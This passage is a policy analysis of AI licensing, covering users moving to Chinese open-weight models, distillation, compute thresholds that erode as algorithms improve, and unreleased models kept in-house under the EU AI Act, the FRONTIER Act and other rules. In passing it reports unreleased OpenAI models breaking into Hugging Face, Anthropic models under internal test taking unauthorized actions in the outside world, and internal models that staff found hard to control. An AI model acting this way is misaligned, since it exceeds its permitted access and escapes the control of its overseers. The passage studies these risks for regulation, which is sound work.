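No leading developer seems to have moved to another country because of AI rules, but American developers have built on Chinese weights. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March, three months before the ban on Fable. A licence for training large models could encourage more developers to build on open-weight models, since this takes much less computation than training from scratch.

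### Attempts to close the open channel

Governments might also restrict the models that users would move to. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the United States had not blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers or banned their models outright, and describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives. In July, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published an open letter about open-source AI. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asks whether the companies were sincere. Nvidia, at least, has a clear commercial interest in open models, because it sells chips to whoever runs them.

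The Chinese government may act first. The Economist reports that the government was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models, including downloads of open weights from outside China. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either. Such limits would not remove the weights already on foreign computers, but they could stop the supply of better ones. Users who had left American models to escape sudden restrictions would then face similar restrictions on Chinese models.

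### How much open models owe to closed ones

The formula for the lead relied on the assumption that delaying closed models would not slow open ones. But open-weight developers learn from closed models, partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of doing this with their models. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts and introduced new defences, according to Zhou.

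Let k be the share of open-weight progress that has to wait for the release of new closed models. Then

lead = L − (1 − k)D

With a six-month lag and a three-month delay, the lead is 3 months if k is 0, as before, and 4.5 months if k is ½. If k is 1, open-weight developers wait as long as everyone else, and the lead stays at 6 months. When k is above 0, a licence would send fewer users to open-weight models than the simple formula implies, and would also slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

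The value of k is unknown, but K3 suggests that it's well below 1. Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so Moonshot can hardly have learned much from Fable. It may have learned from older closed models, but a permanent licensing system would have delayed those too. Chinese developers have also made advances of their own, especially in running models cheaply, partly because they are short of chips. For example, they make heavy use of designs that activate only the relevant parts of a model for each request.

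Closed developers can also respond by cutting prices. Ramp found that the effective price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of cuts. Businesses that used frontier models less mostly switched to cheaper models from the same two companies. For many customers, the easiest alternative to a delayed frontier model is therefore another American model, which may also need a licence.

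### Which users would move, and what they would gain

If licensing moves users to open-weight or foreign models, the harm to safety depends on who moves. A shop that switches to DeepSeek to write product descriptions creates no new danger and pays less for the same work. Criminals who want a model without safeguards can download one whether or not closed models need a licence. A licence for closed models also would not cover open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI found in October could read security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

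Displacement could still add to the danger indirectly. The money that departing customers spend helps Chinese developers train the next open-weight model. On Vercel the amounts were still modest in July, when open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens but 8.6% of spending. Governments also lose sight of how the models are used, because a developer can monitor for misuse on its own servers but not on a customer's.

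Open weights also have benefits that a regulator should weigh against these drawbacks. Competition between hosting companies keeps prices low, and a company that has stored a copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer or a government decides. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model for tasks that closed models refuse.

A slow licence would also hurt defenders most. If approval took three months, attackers could keep using the latest open-weight models while banks and software companies waited to use better closed models to find flaws in their software. Before the June order, Anthropic had given key institutions in about 15 countries early access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software. A licensing law could allow the same early access during a review, which would spare those institutions most of the delay and give them less reason to switch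 to open-weight or foreign models.

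## Models below the threshold and models kept in-house

Besides publishing a model's weights or moving abroad, a developer can avoid needing a licence by training a model just small enough to fall outside the rule, or by keeping a model for its own staff instead of releasing it.

### Where the lines are

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), applies above 10²⁶ operations. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois use the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier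 AI Goes Federal*. The text of the House FRONTIER Act gives the number as 10 × 26, which is 260, but this is evidently a misprint for 10²⁶.

The tests of company size differ more. The June draft would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year and reserved its heaviest duties for those above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's test uses both revenue and AI spending over three years. The newcomer from the discussion of fees earns $200 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on computing to train its first frontier model. It would have stayed in the June draft's lower tier until its revenue passed $500 million, but would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act after about a year.

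| Rule | Training computation | Test of company size | Who can move the computing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | The European Commission, up or down |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | None | The energy secretary, if Congress passes a joint resolution |
| June 2026 House draft | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million for any duty, $500 million for the heaviest | Officials recommend changes each year from 2028 |
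| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | None for basic duties, revenue and AI spending for the rest | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

### Why a fixed line covers less each year

A one-watt radio disturbs no more receivers today than it did in 1985, but 10²⁶ operations buy a more capable model every year. Much of the improvement comes from better algorithms. Suppose that an ability takes C₀ operations to train today, and that developers learn to reach it with g times less computation each year. After t years it takes

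C = C₀ / gᵗ

If g is 3, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years and will fall below the American threshold about five weeks later. Biometric Update raised this problem when the Hawley–Blumenthal bill appeared.

Developers also train small models on the answers of larger ones. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate such data. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention generating data. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations on the answers of a much larger one might therefore count as a 10²⁵ model under that definition, regardless of what it had learned from the larger model.

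A weaker model can also make up ground by working longer on each problem. Suppose that it solves a hard programming problem in 5% of attempts, and that automatic tests show when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

None of the four thresholds counts this computation, because it takes place after training.

### What the same money buys two years later

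Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. For Epoch AI, they tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. Over two years that makes

13² = 169

In January 2025, answering a question from a PhD-level science exam with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents, so $1,000 bought about 3,300 answers. The price on this exam fell 725-fold in under 18 months, enough for $1,000 to buy 2.4 million answers. At the average rate of decline, $1,000 would buy about 560,000 answers after two years.

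New abilities, which matter most for licensing, get cheaper fastest. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the slowdown is steady, the cost falls about 350-fold over those two years, an average of √(75 × 4.7), or about 19-fold, a year.

These figures depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a fall of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Over two years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 10-fold. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall.

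The estimate also covers the cost of running models, which can fall even if the amount of computation used in training stays the same. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, but the smaller model costs roughly a tenth as much to run.

Models that fit on a home computer provide better evidence that models below the threshold can gain frontier abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Such a card might hold a model with 30 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU's threshold. Developers can tune small models to public tests, so the true lag may be longer. But even if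 it were two years, a threshold would only delay the unregulated spread of an ability.

### Staying just below a line

If developers shrink models to escape a rule, their training runs should bunch just below the threshold, with a gap just above it. French companies show this pattern at 50 employees, where labour law adds duties and unusually many companies stop at 49.

The leading AI developers have little reason to do the same. Suppose a model gains a fixed amount of ability from each tenfold increase in computation. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would give up only 4% of that amount by stopping at 10²⁶. One planning 10²⁷ would give up the full amount, along with the lead its customers pay for. Developers should therefore be tempted to stay below a threshold mainly when their models would have landed close to it anyway.

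Leading models now take well over 10²⁶ operations to train, so the duties that California has imposed above that threshold since January 2026 have not kept their developers below it. Anthropic even proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵. But California's law requires published plans and reports, which are a small burden for these companies. A licence that could block a release would give them a stronger reason to keep their models below the threshold, so their behaviour under the Californian law is weak evidence of how they would respond to licensing.

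Bunching among smaller developers just below the threshold would be hard to detect. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train a closed model, and outside estimates that might be off by a factor of two can't distinguish a training run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations from one of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Finding many models below the threshold would not prove much, because small models are cheap to run and would sell without any rule. As with users who switch models, only models that developers shrank because of the rule count as displacement. A regulator could look for a shift from just above the threshold to just below it after a rule took effect, but it would need developers to report training computation for models on both sides of the threshold.

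### Models that stay inside the company

A company that needs permission only to release a model can use it in-house without asking. Companies already do this for months at a time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Some models may never be released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

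By November, keeping the strongest models in-house had become a serious option. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling access through products for particular fields, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't give the test results, so it is better evidence of what staff believe than of what the models can do.

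OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Events support Anthropic's point. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and Fortune (2026) reports that models Anthropic was testing internally also took unauthorized actions in the outside world. An AI model on a company's own servers may get onto the internet, unlike a radio transmitter in a shielded room, which causes no interference outside it.

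In-house models can also have more freedom than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. Staff may let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. If an in-house model helps design its successor, a fault could affect later models that the public uses. Criminals can't open an account to use an in-house model, so keeping it in-house reduces deliberate misuse by outsiders, as long as nobody steals the weights, but it does much less to prevent loss of control.

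None of these models is known to have stayed in-house because of a licence. Companies hold models back because they are unfinished, expensive to run or too dangerous to sell. A licence for releases could lead companies to keep more models in-house, though, because they must divide a limited supply of chips between customers and their own research. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $10 from customers and is worth $8 to the company's researchers. A licence costing the equivalent of $3 an hour would reduce the earnings from customers to $7, and the company would give the chip to its researchers. If research were worth only $4 an hour, the company would keep serving customers.

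Even if the company still releases the model, a three-month review would extend six months of in-house use to nine months. During that time the company could use the model to build the next one, while outsiders could not look for its faults.

### Which laws reach in-house use

Whether the EU AI Act covers in-house models is disputed. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or who puts a system into service or uses it. A company that runs a system for its own staff has arguably put it into service, but the systemic-risk duties apply to models rather than systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, argues that a model built into an in-house system counts as placed on the market. It relies on the Act's *Recital 97*, but that recital also excludes models used for research, development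 or prototyping before they reach the market, and research is a major use of in-house models. Pistillo considers the question open.

California's and New York's laws explicitly cover in-house use and require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks, normally every quarter. Kwon and Casper object that the laws don't define important terms such as "extensively" and provide no independent check on the summaries. California also protects employees who report dangers, which matters more for in-house models because no customer or outside researcher can notice a problem.

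The Hawley–Blumenthal bill seems to be enforceable before a developer releases a model, though Kwon and Casper read it as enforceable only after release. It requires anyone who takes steps to start a training run to join the testing programme, and backs that duty with daily fines. A company could still argue that a model it never offers to anyone is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill's definition requires. The bill also gives officials no power to stop a company from using a model in-house, whatever the tests find.

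The FRONTIER Act is the clearest of these measures. It would require a large developer's safety framework to cover decisions about using a model in-house as well as releasing it. The developer would normally also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from in-house use every three months. Licensed auditors would examine in-house use at very large developers, and emergency orders could suspend in-house use.

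| Rule | Does it cover a model used only in-house? | What officials would receive | Power to stop in-house use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | A safety framework and incident reports, if it applies | Unclear |
| SB 53 | Yes, mainly at large developers | Risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably | Code, data and weights on request | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, mainly at large developers | Risk summaries, incident reports and auditors' reports | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks |

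The FRONTIER Act's size tests leave a gap. A developer counts as large only if its revenue over three years exceeds $50 million, however much it spends. A company funded by investors and with no sales could spend $10 billion on training and still not need a framework, audit or risk summary. It would have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders, but officials might not know it had a dangerous model until something went wrong. Replacing "and" with "or" between the revenue and spending tests would close the gap, but it would also cover companies with modest AI budgets and large sales of other things.

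### Moving the line, testing below it and licensing training

Governments can update ageing thresholds, but they first have to decide in which direction. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, whose dangers nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise as their developers use more computation. If the aim is to control a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, it has to fall as algorithms improve. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider advances in algorithms when they review the threshold every two years, but only lets them raise it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow changes in either direction, but only by an act of Congress.

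Lowering the threshold brings in many more developers. If an H100 chip trains at two-fifths of its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours. At 68 cents an hour, the chips alone cost about $47 million. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10²⁴ operations after four years to cover equally capable models. At that price, a run of that size costs less than $500,000 in chips, which many universities and start-ups can afford. Licensing would then lose the advantage of having few companies to supervise.

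Capability tests could catch dangerous models below the threshold without putting duties on every small developer. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission treat a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above the threshold. But somebody has to test the smaller models. Screening 500 of them a year at $100,000 each would cost a government $50 million, half the yearly budget that the June draft would have authorised for CAISI, the US testing body, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Developers would also lose some certainty, because they can calculate a model's training computation in advance but can't know how it will do on a test. Tests may also miss a dangerous ability that a model has.

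Attaching the licence to training, as ControlAI proposes, would cover models that a company never intends to release. It would also multiply the regulator's work. Five companies that each train two models a year for release would need ten licences a year. If each company also trained 20 exploratory versions above the threshold, the regulator would have 110 applications to judge, and it would have to judge them before there were any models to test. Any delays would hold up experiments as well as products, including experiments meant to make models safer.

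A training licence also becomes outdated quickly. Kwon and Casper point out that in-house models are not fixed in one version by a release date, so staff can keep retraining them and connecting them to new tools. A model that was harmless when the regulator approved its training might be running other AI systems six months later. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Inspectors at an AI company could follow a model as it changed, but they would need access to the company's most valuable secrets, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire them from a small pool of experts.
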